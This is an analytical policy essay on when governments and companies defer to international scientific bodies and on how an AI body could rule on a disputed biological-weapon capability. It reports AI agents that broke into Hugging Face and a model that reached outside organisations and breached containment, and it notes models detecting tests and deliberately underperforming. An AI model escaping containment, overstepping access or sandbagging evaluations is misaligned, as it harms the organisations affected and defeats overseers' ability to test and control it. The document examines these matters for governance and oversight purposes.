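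In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

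The panel discussed these incidents with Virkkunen at a special meeting on 9 October. Members warned that leading labs were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). They later contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The panel has thus influenced an investigation without issuing an alert.

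At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding what to work on first in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention an alert. The implementing regulation does not clearly require anyone to publish alerts, so a confidential one is possible.

### Whether a legal consequence makes labs listen

The October requests support the view that labs take an assessment more seriously when the law backs it. OpenAI and Anthropic could choose what to include in their voluntary documents, but they now have to answer the AI Office's questions, and the Commission can fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. For a lab with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. The UN panel has no such powers. It is too early to say how much difference the Commission's powers have made, because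 the companies' answers are not public.

The threat also depends on the Commission's willingness to carry it out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to gain the ability to verify what companies report about their own models. A lab that knows the Commission has many opportunities to decline to act may reasonably expect never to face an order.

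Others would expect legal consequences to give labs a reason to contest every finding in court. Whether the Act covers the two incidents is already disputed, although the Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened while the labs were testing their models. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If Scannell is right, the Commission might be unable to act on an alert about the invented model until the lab released it.

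None of this is about whether the models are dangerous. A lab with good lawyers may prefer to argue about the scope of the law, because it is more likely to win that argument than one about its own test results.

But companies can also challenge the science in court. In 2020, the EU classified some powder forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Companies sued, and in 2022 an EU court annulled the classification because the expert committee behind it had not considered everything relevant to a key study. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment in 2025. A lab probably couldn't challenge an alert directly, because alerts aren't binding, but it could challenge an order based on one and dispute the panel's reasoning in the same way.

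Experts who expect this may wait for stronger evidence before issuing an alert, even though the Act allows them to act on a reasonable suspicion. Labs may also become less willing to invite outsiders such as METR to investigate an incident if a published report could lead to a fine. That would be a serious loss, because the UN panel relied on METR's investigation of OpenAI.

Litigation also has benefits, because judges can correct real mistakes, and an alert that survives their scrutiny gives other labs and governments more reason to trust the panel. Suing does not by itself suspend an order, so a lab could not keep a restricted model on sale by going to court. The two views are also compatible, since a lab would be unlikely to spend years fighting an order it did not take seriously. However, the titanium dioxide dispute lasted about five years, and a leading AI model may be obsolete within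 a year. Even a lab that obeyed an order at once might still insist that the panel was wrong, as Anthropic did when the US government made it withdraw Fable.

### States outside the Union

The Commission can remove a model from the EU market, but it can't stop the lab from selling the same model in India or Brazil. A lab might change its model everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions, or it might leave the EU. If someone used the model to start an epidemic in a country where it was still available, the disease could reach Europe. The Commission also couldn't recall copies of a model's weights that people had already downloaded.

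Governments outside the EU have no formal role in the process. They can't ask the panel to examine a model, they can't see the confidential evidence behind an alert, and they have no seat on the Board that the AI Office must inform. A small country with no AI experts could still use a published alert as a warning, but it would have to trust the panel on much of it and rely on its own laws to respond.

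The arrangement would persuade the United States even less. Most of the labs it affects are American, while EU rules reserve at least four-fifths of the panel's seats for Europeans and leave every decision to the Commission. American officials could suspect protectionism even if the panel's science were excellent. An alert about a model from a European company such as Mistral would do more to ease that suspicion than further evidence against OpenAI.

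*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Virkkunen has promised to keep pursuing an international agreement despite American resistance.

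## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No single feature of these bodies explains when governments and companies accepted their findings. The table compares the features most likely to matter. "Deferred" in the last column is a loose term, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a government took a body's word or had reached the same conclusion itself.

| Case | Who appoints the experts | Access to evidence | Government approval | Legal trigger | Cost of accepting the finding | Who deferred |
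|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO emergencies | WHO's Director-General | Reports from states; entry only with permission | Not needed | Vaccine contracts in 2009; otherwise weak | High for the country with the outbreak, low for most others | Most governments on the danger, fewer on travel |
| IAEA on Iraq, 2003 | The agency | Right to inspect, by Security Council order | Not needed | None | High for the United States, which was preparing to invade | The CIA, privately and in part |
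| IAEA on Iran, 2025 | The agency | Treaty right, which Iran now blocks | Board vote on non-compliance | Report to the Security Council, subject to vetoes | High for Iran | A majority of the Board; not Iran, Russia or China |
| IPCC | Bureaus that governments elect | Mostly published research | Line by line for summaries | None | High for oil exporters | Most governments on the text, fewer in their policies |
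| Ozone Trends Panel, 1988 | NASA | Existing measurements | Not needed | None, though governments could tighten the ozone treaty | Moderate for DuPont, which could sell substitutes | DuPont |
| IARC on glyphosate | IARC | Published studies | Not needed | Automatic listing in California | High for Monsanto | California, automatically; not Monsanto, the EU or the EPA |
| UN panel on the Hugging Face incident | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Company disclosures and METR's report | Not needed | None | Low for OpenAI | Nobody clearly |
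| METR on Anthropic's risk reports | METR | By Anthropic's permission | Not needed | None | Low so far | Nobody clearly |
| Commerce Department on Fable 5 | Not public | Reports from Amazon and other companies | The government made the ruling | Export licence order | High for Anthropic | Nobody; Anthropic complied under protest |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Through the Commission | Needed to act on an alert, not to issue one | The AI Office must decide within two weeks | Possible loss of the EU market | No announced alert yet |

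### How the three accounts fare

Unfair procedures have hurt these bodies more than fair ones have helped them. WHO's silence about payments to its advisers did it lasting damage after H1N1. IARC's openness did not stop Monsanto from attacking the agency, or persuade the European Union to prefer its ruling to EFSA's. A fair procedure seems to deprive critics of one argument but give them little reason to agree.

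The expertise account correctly predicts that India, which had its own glaciologists, would challenge the IPCC. It fits DuPont less well, because DuPont knew more about CFCs than almost anyone and still accepted the Ozone Trends Panel's conclusion. DuPont had its own scientist on the panel and could see how the panel had reached that conclusion. This suggests that a well-informed company can sometimes be easier to convince than a badly informed one.

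The best evidence that a scientific body gains authority from a record of being right is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, in which rival governments made the end of sanctions depend on the findings of the IAEA, the agency that had been right about Iraq. But the IPCC recovered from its glacier error, which suggests that a body can make a mistake without permanently losing its authority.

None of the accounts explains why the American position on WHO, the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report changed so much when the government changed, or why Russia and China reversed their votes on Iran between 2006 and 2026. In each case, politics outside the body changed more than the body's own conduct did.

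These cases probably make deference look rarer than it is, because disputed findings get more attention than routine inspection reports that governments accept. Ten cases are also too few to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Experiments can separate them, but participants usually have much less at stake.

### Surveys of citizens and elites

The most direct test comes from Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*. In late 2016 they surveyed 5,721 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States through online panels. They randomly divided people into seven groups. Six groups read a short favourable statement about an international organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and the seventh read nothing. Everyone then rated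 their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. Each person did this three times, for the UN's work on security, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Three of the statements were about procedure and three about performance. All six raised confidence by a statistically significant amount:

- Improving democracy within countries (performance): 0.53 points
- Making decisions efficiently (procedure): 0.46
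- Making decisions openly (procedure): 0.43
- Distributing benefits equally (performance): 0.38
- Solving problems effectively (performance): 0.37
- Giving countries an equal say (procedure): 0.26

The procedural statements raised confidence by an average of 0.38 points and the performance statements by 0.43, so neither was clearly more important. An effect of half a point is modest on this scale, but Dellmuth and colleagues point out that it is about as large as the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. They also think the experiment understates the real effects, because people respond more strongly to bad news than to good and each group read only one sentence. But people gave their ratings immediately, and the effect of one sentence may not last.

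The results also depended on the organisation. Five of the six statements made a significant difference for the IMF, but only two did for the UN's security work and none for its climate work. Splitting the sample made effects harder to detect, so this does not show that procedure and performance are irrelevant to climate bodies. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may demand more of organisations with more power over them, or may already have firm opinions about UN climate work. Stockholm University's summary of the research, *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, favours the second explanation. If that is right, a new AI body would gain more from good design in its early years, before people associate it with a political side.

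The experiment only partly tests the three accounts. The statement about efficiency did not mention experts, and no statement mentioned that an organisation's earlier findings had turned out to be true. Participants also did not have to accept an unwelcome finding. Someone could have slightly more confidence in the IMF after reading a sentence about it and still reject its next report on their own country.

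Ministers and executives will decide whether to accept a ruling on an AI model, so their opinions matter more directly than the public's. Between 2017 and 2019, Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen surveyed officials, politicians, business leaders, journalists, researchers and campaigners in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. These elites generally thought better of international organisations than ordinary citizens did. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers warned that this gap could be a major challenge for international cooperation. A minister who trusts a body may have to answer to voters who don't, and a rival can promise to withdraw from it.

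Elites tended to consider an organisation legitimate if they were satisfied with how democratic, effective and fair it was. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the influence could run the other way. An official who already likes the UN will probably describe its procedures as fair.

### What a comparison of environmental assessments found

Surveys measure opinions, not what governments do with a finding. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) introduce a set of studies that looked for changes in policy, behaviour and how people discussed a problem. They first expected a report's content, and its authors' links with policymakers, to explain most of the differences in influence. After an initial round of research, they concluded that they should study the whole process by which scientists and officials dealt with one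 another, before and after the report came out.

Two of the studies, both about formerly communist countries in Europe, explain the influence of assessments differently. Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence there mainly because politics had changed, not because the assessments had improved. Liliana Andonova compared how Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and attributed the difference to how the assessments were carried out, from collecting data to writing the final reports. A body can therefore improve its chances of being heard by working closely with the people it hopes to influence, but it may still have to wait for a receptive government.

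The same assessment can also succeed with one audience and fail with another. Frank Biermann found that global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. In Zimbabwe, some farmers used forecasts based on El Niño when deciding what to plant, while others did not. Clark and colleagues concluded that even an assessment with all three qualities in Cash's earlier framework (relevance, credibility and a fair process) may have little influence. They chose their cases to develop ideas and left rigorous testing to others.

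### Law as a fourth source of force

Legal triggers can make a finding matter even to people who think it is wrong. The best-documented international example is food safety. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies run, sets voluntary standards, such as the maximum residue of a drug in meat. But since 1995, the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety measures has required members to base their rules on international standards where these exist, unless they can justify a higher level of protection.

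That year, Codex had to decide on limits for five growth hormones used in cattle. The European Union had banned such hormones since the 1980s, while the United States used them widely and wanted to export the beef. A separate committee of scientists had already assessed the hormones, but the decision belonged to governments. The minutes of the Codex Alimentarius Commission record that the EU tried to postpone the decision until after a scientific conference of its own, and lost by 31 votes to 28. All 14 EU members that voted supported delay, which looks more like a common trade position than 14 separate readings of the toxicology. Codex then adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, in a secret ballot that the United States had requested. The European observer said the secrecy cast doubt on the value of Codex's work.

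According to Hansard (1995), a British minister assured Parliament that October that the limits were not binding. The United States and Canada nevertheless challenged the European ban at the WTO, where a panel ruled in 1997 that the EU's rules had to conform to the Codex standards. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals at the WTO, rejected this in 1998 because it would have turned recommendations into binding law. It explained that governments had three options:

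1. Adopt the international standard in full. The WTO will then presume that the rule is lawful, although a challenger can try to prove otherwise.
2. Adopt part of the standard, without the benefit of that presumption.
3. Choose a higher level of protection. This is a right, not an exception, but the government still has to meet the agreement's other requirements.

One of those requirements is a risk assessment. According to a University of Reading summary, the Appellate Body reversed two of the panel's three conclusions but upheld this requirement. The EU had cited IARC's 1987 reports on hormones and cancer. The panel said these reports dealt with the hormones in general, not with the small residues in meat from treated cattle, and the Appellate Body accepted the panel's treatment of this evidence. IARC's hazard finding therefore could not replace an assessment of the risk from eating the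 beef.

The EU lost the case but kept the ban. After it missed a May 1999 deadline to comply, arbitrators estimated the harm to American exports at $116.8 million a year, and the United States put 100% tariffs on European products worth that amount (USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*). Canada received permission to impose sanctions of C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. In 2003 the EU made the ban permanent for one hormone and provisional for five others.

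In 2008 the Appellate Body overturned a finding against the revised ban (The Cattle Site, *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*, 2008) and another against the continued American and Canadian sanctions (InforMEA). The next year, the EU and the United States reached a compromise in which the EU would admit more duty-free beef from untreated cattle and the United States would reduce its list of tariffs.

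The law therefore gave the Codex standard force but did not convince the EU that the standard was right. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* explains that the United States had already imposed retaliatory tariffs from 1989 to 1996, so the law did not create the conflict either. It added a duty to produce evidence and a penalty for failing to do so. California's trigger instead lists a chemical automatically, while an EU alert on AI only obliges the AI Office to make a decision. A government can reject a Codex standard, but if another government challenges its rule, it needs its own assessment to support that rule.

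The link to trade law also gave countries a stronger reason to fight over the standards themselves. In 2012, Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that a Codex limit makes it easier for exporters to challenge other countries' bans. This time the EU asked for a secret ballot, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2012). The United States welcomed the result but said voting should be a rare exception to consensus. Codex voted again in 2023, on limits for another growth promoter, zilpaterol (Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023)).

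A two-vote majority is enough to adopt a standard, but it gives the 67 governments on the losing side little reason to think the science is settled. Members of an AI body would face similar pressure to vote for their own countries' companies if the body's findings could restrict a lab's sales.

### When acceptance is cheap

A sceptic could explain much of this more simply, by saying that governments and companies accept findings when doing so requires little sacrifice. Clark and colleagues describe a related view among scholars of international relations, who doubt that other countries' science often sways governments. On this view, each government discounts information from the others because it assumes they use it to gain an advantage.

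In many of the cases, companies and governments were more willing to accept a judgment when it asked little of them. OpenAI endorsed international standards that did not yet exist, after a finding that largely repeated its own disclosures. Governments accepted WHO's emergency declarations, which obliged them to do very little, but often rejected its travel advice, which asked them to take a risk at their own borders. They approve IPCC summaries that commit them to nothing. Monsanto and the Bush administration, which had a great deal to lose, rejected the findings against them. DuPont's support for regulation rose and fell with its commercial plans.

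Some cases are harder to explain this way. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda agreed in May 2026 that their Ebola outbreak was an international emergency, even though they could expect other countries to close their borders to them. They may also have expected aid. DuPont's sudden decision to phase out CFCs is also hard to explain by cost alone. Regulation had become more likely, but largely because of the panel's finding.

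The losses a government expects from accepting a body's findings also fail to explain why the United States left WHO and the IPCC when it did, because those losses had not suddenly grown. The losses that matter may be those of the politicians in office, whose supporters may dislike international institutions. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test. The EU's long refusal to accept hormone-treated beef looks damaging to the EU if one counts the tariffs that followed, but much less so if one considers the consumers whom accepting the beef would have angered. Unless someone estimates the losses before a government responds, a sceptic can always find one large enough to explain a rejection.

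The explanation also predicts what governments say and do better than it predicts what their experts believe. In 2003, the IAEA's evidence about the Niger documents persuaded the CIA's analysts, but those analysts did not decide whether to invade Iraq.

The survey experiment gives another reason to doubt that acceptance depends only on what people stand to lose. Because Dellmuth and colleagues assigned the statements at random, differences in people's interests can't account for the changes in confidence. But their respondents risked nothing by trusting the IMF a little more. Good procedure and performance may matter most when people have little to lose by accepting a judgment, and may not be enough to make a state give up its justification for a war or a company give up its main product.

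Other governments can sometimes change the incentives to accept a judgment. Iran's cooperation with inspectors rose and fell with the sanctions relief it received, although the inspectors had not become less expert.

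## How an AI body could rule on a disputed dangerous capability

The lab and the foreign institute in the invented case still disagree about whether the new model gives a novice meaningful help toward a biological weapon. No international body has a procedure for settling this. The UN panel does not test models, and the EU's panel can only ask a regulator to investigate one. A body that wanted both sides to accept its answer could take seven steps: define the question, secure access to the model, have rival countries test it separately, hear the lab's reply, publish the ruling with any dissent, set an expiry date for the ruling, and allow an appeal.

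### Fixing the question before anyone tests

"Meaningful help" must be defined before anyone can test for it. One testable version is whether the model, without its safety filters, makes people with no laboratory training at least twice as likely to complete a chosen set of harmless laboratory tasks as people who have only the internet. The tasks should be practical because, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out, there is a large gap between using AI to describe a dangerous design and carrying it out.

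Governments, rather than virologists, should set the threshold, because doing so means judging how much danger is acceptable. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in the Oxford paper *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted the UN panel to have a working group that would define risk and offer "possible thresholds". Governments could presumably have chosen among these. In the end, the panel's members chose their own working groups.

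The mid-2025 laboratory trial shows why the body should choose its measure in advance. Its results could support several different stories:

- On the main outcome, finishing the core sequence of tasks, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group.
- In growing cells, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant.
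- When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

The lab could publicise the first result, and the institute could publicise the last. Hong and colleagues registered which result they planned to rely on before the trial began, so readers can check that choice.

The body also has to decide what to say if the evidence is unclear. The trial's estimate of how much AI multiplied success on a typical task ranged from 0.74 to 2.62. If the threshold were three, the answer would be "no", because the whole range is below it, but if it were two, the answer would be "we can't tell". Governments should agree beforehand whether a lab may release a model after that answer, since otherwise each side will claim that the other has the burden of proof.

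A question fixed in advance may be the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better on biology problems than novices using them, so a trial with novices could miss what a more skilful user would get from the same model. A lab could also tune its model to score just under a known threshold. The body should therefore be able to change the question, as long as nobody has seen the results that the change would affect. Hong and colleagues, for example, lowered the amount of harmless virus that counted as success after their trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI.

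### Getting access to the model

The evaluators would need the model without its filters, enough computing power to test it properly, and the results of the lab's own trials. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the evaluators would also want to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. If the lab chose what to show them, it could withhold the most embarrassing evidence.

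An international body can't force a lab to cooperate, so the states that host labs or control large markets would have to agree in advance on what happens when a lab refuses. An AI body could then rule on the refusal itself, as the IAEA's Board did with Iran, and announce that the lab had failed to show that its model was below the threshold.

Labs will object that outsiders could leak their secrets. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that trusted intermediaries, such as national AI institutes, collect data from companies. The intermediaries could combine and anonymise the data before passing it on. This would work well for statistics about how people use a model, but in a dispute over one model, whoever filtered the evidence could determine the answer.

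Evaluators could also use the model on the lab's own computers, so that they never hold a copy. A dishonest lab could then give them a weaker version. The evaluators could make this riskier for the lab by repeating a random sample of their harmless questions on the product after its release and comparing the answers.

### Testing in rival countries

If an American institute and a Chinese one both find that an American lab's model exceeds the threshold, the lab can't easily blame a foreign plot, and China can't easily claim that the American institute was lenient with an American company. Each institute should give its results to the body before seeing the other's.

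Friendly countries have already tried joint testing. In late 2024, institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on school mathematics problems, the American institute measured 96.4% accuracy and Singapore's measured 89.9%. After the institutes shared their code and records, they traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

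The three institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions for a reading test. It scored 82.7 out of 100 in the United States, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If the threshold for danger had been 80, the American institute would have ruled the model dangerous and the other two would have ruled it safe.

The institutes should therefore agree on how to score answers, but each should use its own methods to get the best performance out of the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the same network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes a similar distinction. The highest score that the body can verify matters most for a ruling on capability, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one method that works.

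The network has ten members, including the United States and the European Union but not China. They have practised some of the technical work a ruling would require, but not with a rival state. The network's guide doesn't cover trials with human volunteers or how to interpret results.

The obvious objection is national security. In June the US government restricted foreigners' access even to the filtered Fable 5, so it would hardly give a Chinese institute a version without filters. The institute could use the model's answers to train a Chinese competitor or to learn about pathogens. One compromise is for American and Chinese scientists to design separate tests and watch a third country, such as Singapore, run them. This would be less independent but more likely to happen. Chinese models would have to go through the same process.

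The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue between the US and China would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

### What a positive result means

Even a good test produces many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose 1 model in 20 has the capability, and a test is right 90% of the time whether or not a model has it. Among 2,000 models, 100 have the capability, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 190 of the other 1,900. Only 90 of the 280 flagged models, or about 32%, have the capability.

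Suppose a second institute tests the 280 flagged models, and its mistakes are independent of the first institute's. It flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so 81% of the models that both institutes flag are dangerous.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that the model is dangerous start at 1 to 19. A positive result multiplies them by nine, because it is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous (90%) as if it is harmless (10%). Two positives make the odds 81 to 19. One positive and one negative cancel out, leaving the odds at 1 to 19. So if the lab's test and the institute's test disagree, a body that trusts them equally and thinks they measure the same thing learns nothing from the two results about whether the model is dangerous.

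The 81% figure depends on the second test being independent. Suppose both institutes use many of the same questions, so that half the time the second test repeats the first result. The second test will then flag about 86 of the 90 dangerous models but also about 105 of the 190 harmless ones, so a model flagged by both tests is dangerous only 45% of the time. If the second test always repeats the first, the figure stays at 32%. A laboratory trial would therefore be a better second test than another set of written problems, even one written by a different country.

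Nobody knows whether 1 in 20 is the right starting estimate. If the lab's previous model narrowly missed the threshold, 1 in 2 might be more reasonable, and a single positive result would then be right 90% of the time. The body should publish its starting estimate so that readers who disagree can substitute their own. It should also estimate the accuracy of each test, which may be far below 90%. The mid-2025 trial, for example, would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success.

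Requiring two positives would miss 19 of the 100 dangerous models. Governments would also have to decide whether that is acceptable, which depends on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm.

A laboratory trial can take months to run and publish, so the body could issue a preliminary ruling after the on-screen tests and a final one after the trial. A 32% chance of danger may not justify banning a product, but it could justify asking the lab to wait a few months before publishing the model's weights, because publication can't be undone. The lab might lose customers over a preliminary finding that later proved wrong, so the body would have to publish the probability instead of just calling the result "positive".

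### Hearing the lab's reply

Test results can be wrong for mundane reasons that the lab is well placed to spot. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members of the network, this time without the United States, tested AI agents. In one set of hacking tasks, they found signs of faults in the test setup in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of another's. One task's instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

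The body could give the lab the test records and two weeks to point out errors, then publish the lab's reply alongside its own response. At this stage, the body should not accept evidence that the lab refused to provide earlier. Otherwise the lab would have a reason to wait for the result and then produce only what helped its case.

A lab that sees the records also sees the questions. It could train its next model to do badly on them, so the institutes would have to retire those questions and write new ones, which is expensive. A company with a large legal department could also submit hundreds of trivial complaints in two weeks. The body could limit the reply to factual mistakes and missing evidence, but someone would still have to read everything the company sent.

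### Publishing confidence, dissent and dangerous details

If both tests were positive and independent, the ruling might read: "It is likely that this model, without its filters, at least doubles a novice's chance of completing these tasks. We have medium confidence in the evidence. Seven members agree and two do not. We have not assessed the version on sale." On the climate panel's scale, "likely" would fit the 81% in the example above. The two dissenters should explain their reasons, because governments would draw different conclusions from a disagreement about the data than from one about the test.

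If the body publishes dissenting opinions, the lab concerned will quote them, and a government may pressure its own nationals to dissent. But hiding a disagreement does more damage if it leaks, and the World Health Organization published both sides of its committee's split over mpox without much visible harm.

Under the Oxford proposal, a council of 40 governments would review the panel's annual report. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, and two-thirds of them could change the text. That might be tolerable for a broad survey, but it would let 27 governments rewrite a finding about one company's model. For a capability ruling, governments should be able to add footnotes but not change the text. Morse and colleagues would also let an industry council add footnotes if its members were unanimous, so the lab in question would need its competitors' agreement to object. It would be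 better to let the lab publish its own reply.

Some evidence will be too dangerous to publish. In the mid-2025 trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. An international body could have a similar group decide what to leave out of the public version, and could disclose what kind of material is missing.

Other governments will want somebody they trust to read the full version. But if each reader has a 1% chance of leaking something dangerous, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six readers and about 33% with one reader from each of 40 countries. The body would probably have to settle for a small group. Perhaps the lab's home state would choose one reader, that state's main rival another, and countries without leading labs the rest. A government that had no say in the choice could fairly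 complain.

### Expiry and appeal

A ruling should state when it expires, since test results soon go out of date. A ruling that a model lacks a dangerous capability should expire sooner than a ruling that it has one. People keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model, but a capability that testers have demonstrated won't disappear unless the lab changes the model.

A reassuring ruling might last six months, or until the lab makes a major change. If the body covered 20 models, it would have to issue 40 rulings a year, far more than it could support with laboratory trials. It could repeat the quick on-screen tests and order a new trial only if the scores had risen. A worrying ruling should stay in force until the body reviews it, because otherwise the lab could wait for it to lapse.

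If the lab appeals, it could choose one expert and the body another, and those two could choose a third. None of the three should have worked on the original ruling. They would decide whether the evaluators had tested the wrong version of the model, broken the body's rules or ignored important evidence. The ruling should remain in force during the appeal, which should have a deadline of perhaps 30 days, because a dispute as long as the one over titanium dioxide would last longer than the model stayed in use.

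A ruling that a model is dangerous should stay in force while the lab appeals. The lab can reasonably object that a mistaken ruling may cost it a month's sales, but if appeals suspended rulings, every lab would appeal. Other governments should also be able to appeal against rulings that a model is safe. If only labs can appeal, the process will correct false alarms but not mistaken rulings of safety.

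### Building a record from small predictions

None of this gives a new body a record of being right. Suppose its audience wants to know whether it is right 90% of the time or only 70%. Statisticians would usually accept a 5% chance of mistaking the worse body for something better, and want an 80% chance of recognising the better one. The number of rulings they would need to score is roughly:

((1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.7))² ≈ 25

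The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.842 from the 80% target. The audience could ask for at least 22 correct rulings out of 25. A body that is right 70% of the time would achieve this only about 3% of the time, compared with about 76% for a body that is right 90% of the time. Smaller differences take many more rulings to detect, with about 120 needed to distinguish 80% from 70%.

At two disputed models a year, 25 rulings would take more than 12 years. Many of them would also be impossible to score, because a warning that people heed may prevent the harm that would have proved it right. The body could learn faster by attaching small, dated predictions to each ruling, such as:

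- At least 60% of novices using this model will grow cells successfully by the eighth week of the trial.
- Outside testers will get past the lab's new filter within 30 days.
- A model that anyone can download will match this one's test score by 1 June.

After five rulings with five predictions each, the body would have 25 predictions. It would need somewhat more than that, because predictions about the same model tend to be right or wrong together. It could also inflate its accuracy by predicting only obvious things, so it should publish its predictions in advance and compare its accuracy with that of other forecasters.

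Before the mid-2025 trial's results were known, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they greatly overestimated how well novices would do even without it. A body that had come closer would have gained some credibility with both the lab and the institute. Its accuracy would still not show that it could predict an attack, which depends on far more than laboratory skill.

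### Who could run the procedure

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single institution could be fast, rigorous and inclusive enough. They recommended that the UN and governments write one report together over several years, much as the climate panel does, and that independent scientists write another each year about the most advanced AI. Two reports now exist, but governments have no say over the UN's text, and neither report settles disputes about a particular model.

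The Carnegie paper considered the network of national institutes as a host for the independent report. It rated the network strong on withstanding political disputes but weak on inclusiveness. The rating on political disputes now looks optimistic, since the United States helped lead the network's first joint test but did not take part in the third.

A more promising arrangement would split the work between national governments and the UN. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an option in which governments collect and analyse most of the data, and the UN collates their reports and asks follow-up questions. This would cost the UN less than doing the work itself. For a disputed model, national institutes would run the tests, and UN panel members without ties to AI companies would judge the results. Each country might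 assess its own companies too leniently, so tests by rival countries would be essential.

Two other proposals could supply common rules. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that the UN panel and regulators develop a shared framework for testing advanced models, including thresholds for what companies must disclose. The British government wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would require developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and the government has offered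 the institute's expertise to other countries.

These standards could help with the first step, defining the question, but the British announcement doesn't say who would rule if the independent experts disagreed. Political support is also uncertain. In September, G20 members backed an American-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). A procedure that relied on existing institutes and the UN panel would fit this position better than a new agency.

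Governments could rehearse the procedure by testing a model that anyone can download for a harmless skill, such as helping novices grow ordinary cells. No lab would have to grant access, and the results could be made public. American and Chinese institutes could both take part without sharing secrets, and they would learn whether their tests agreed. The rehearsal would also give the body its first few predictions to score.
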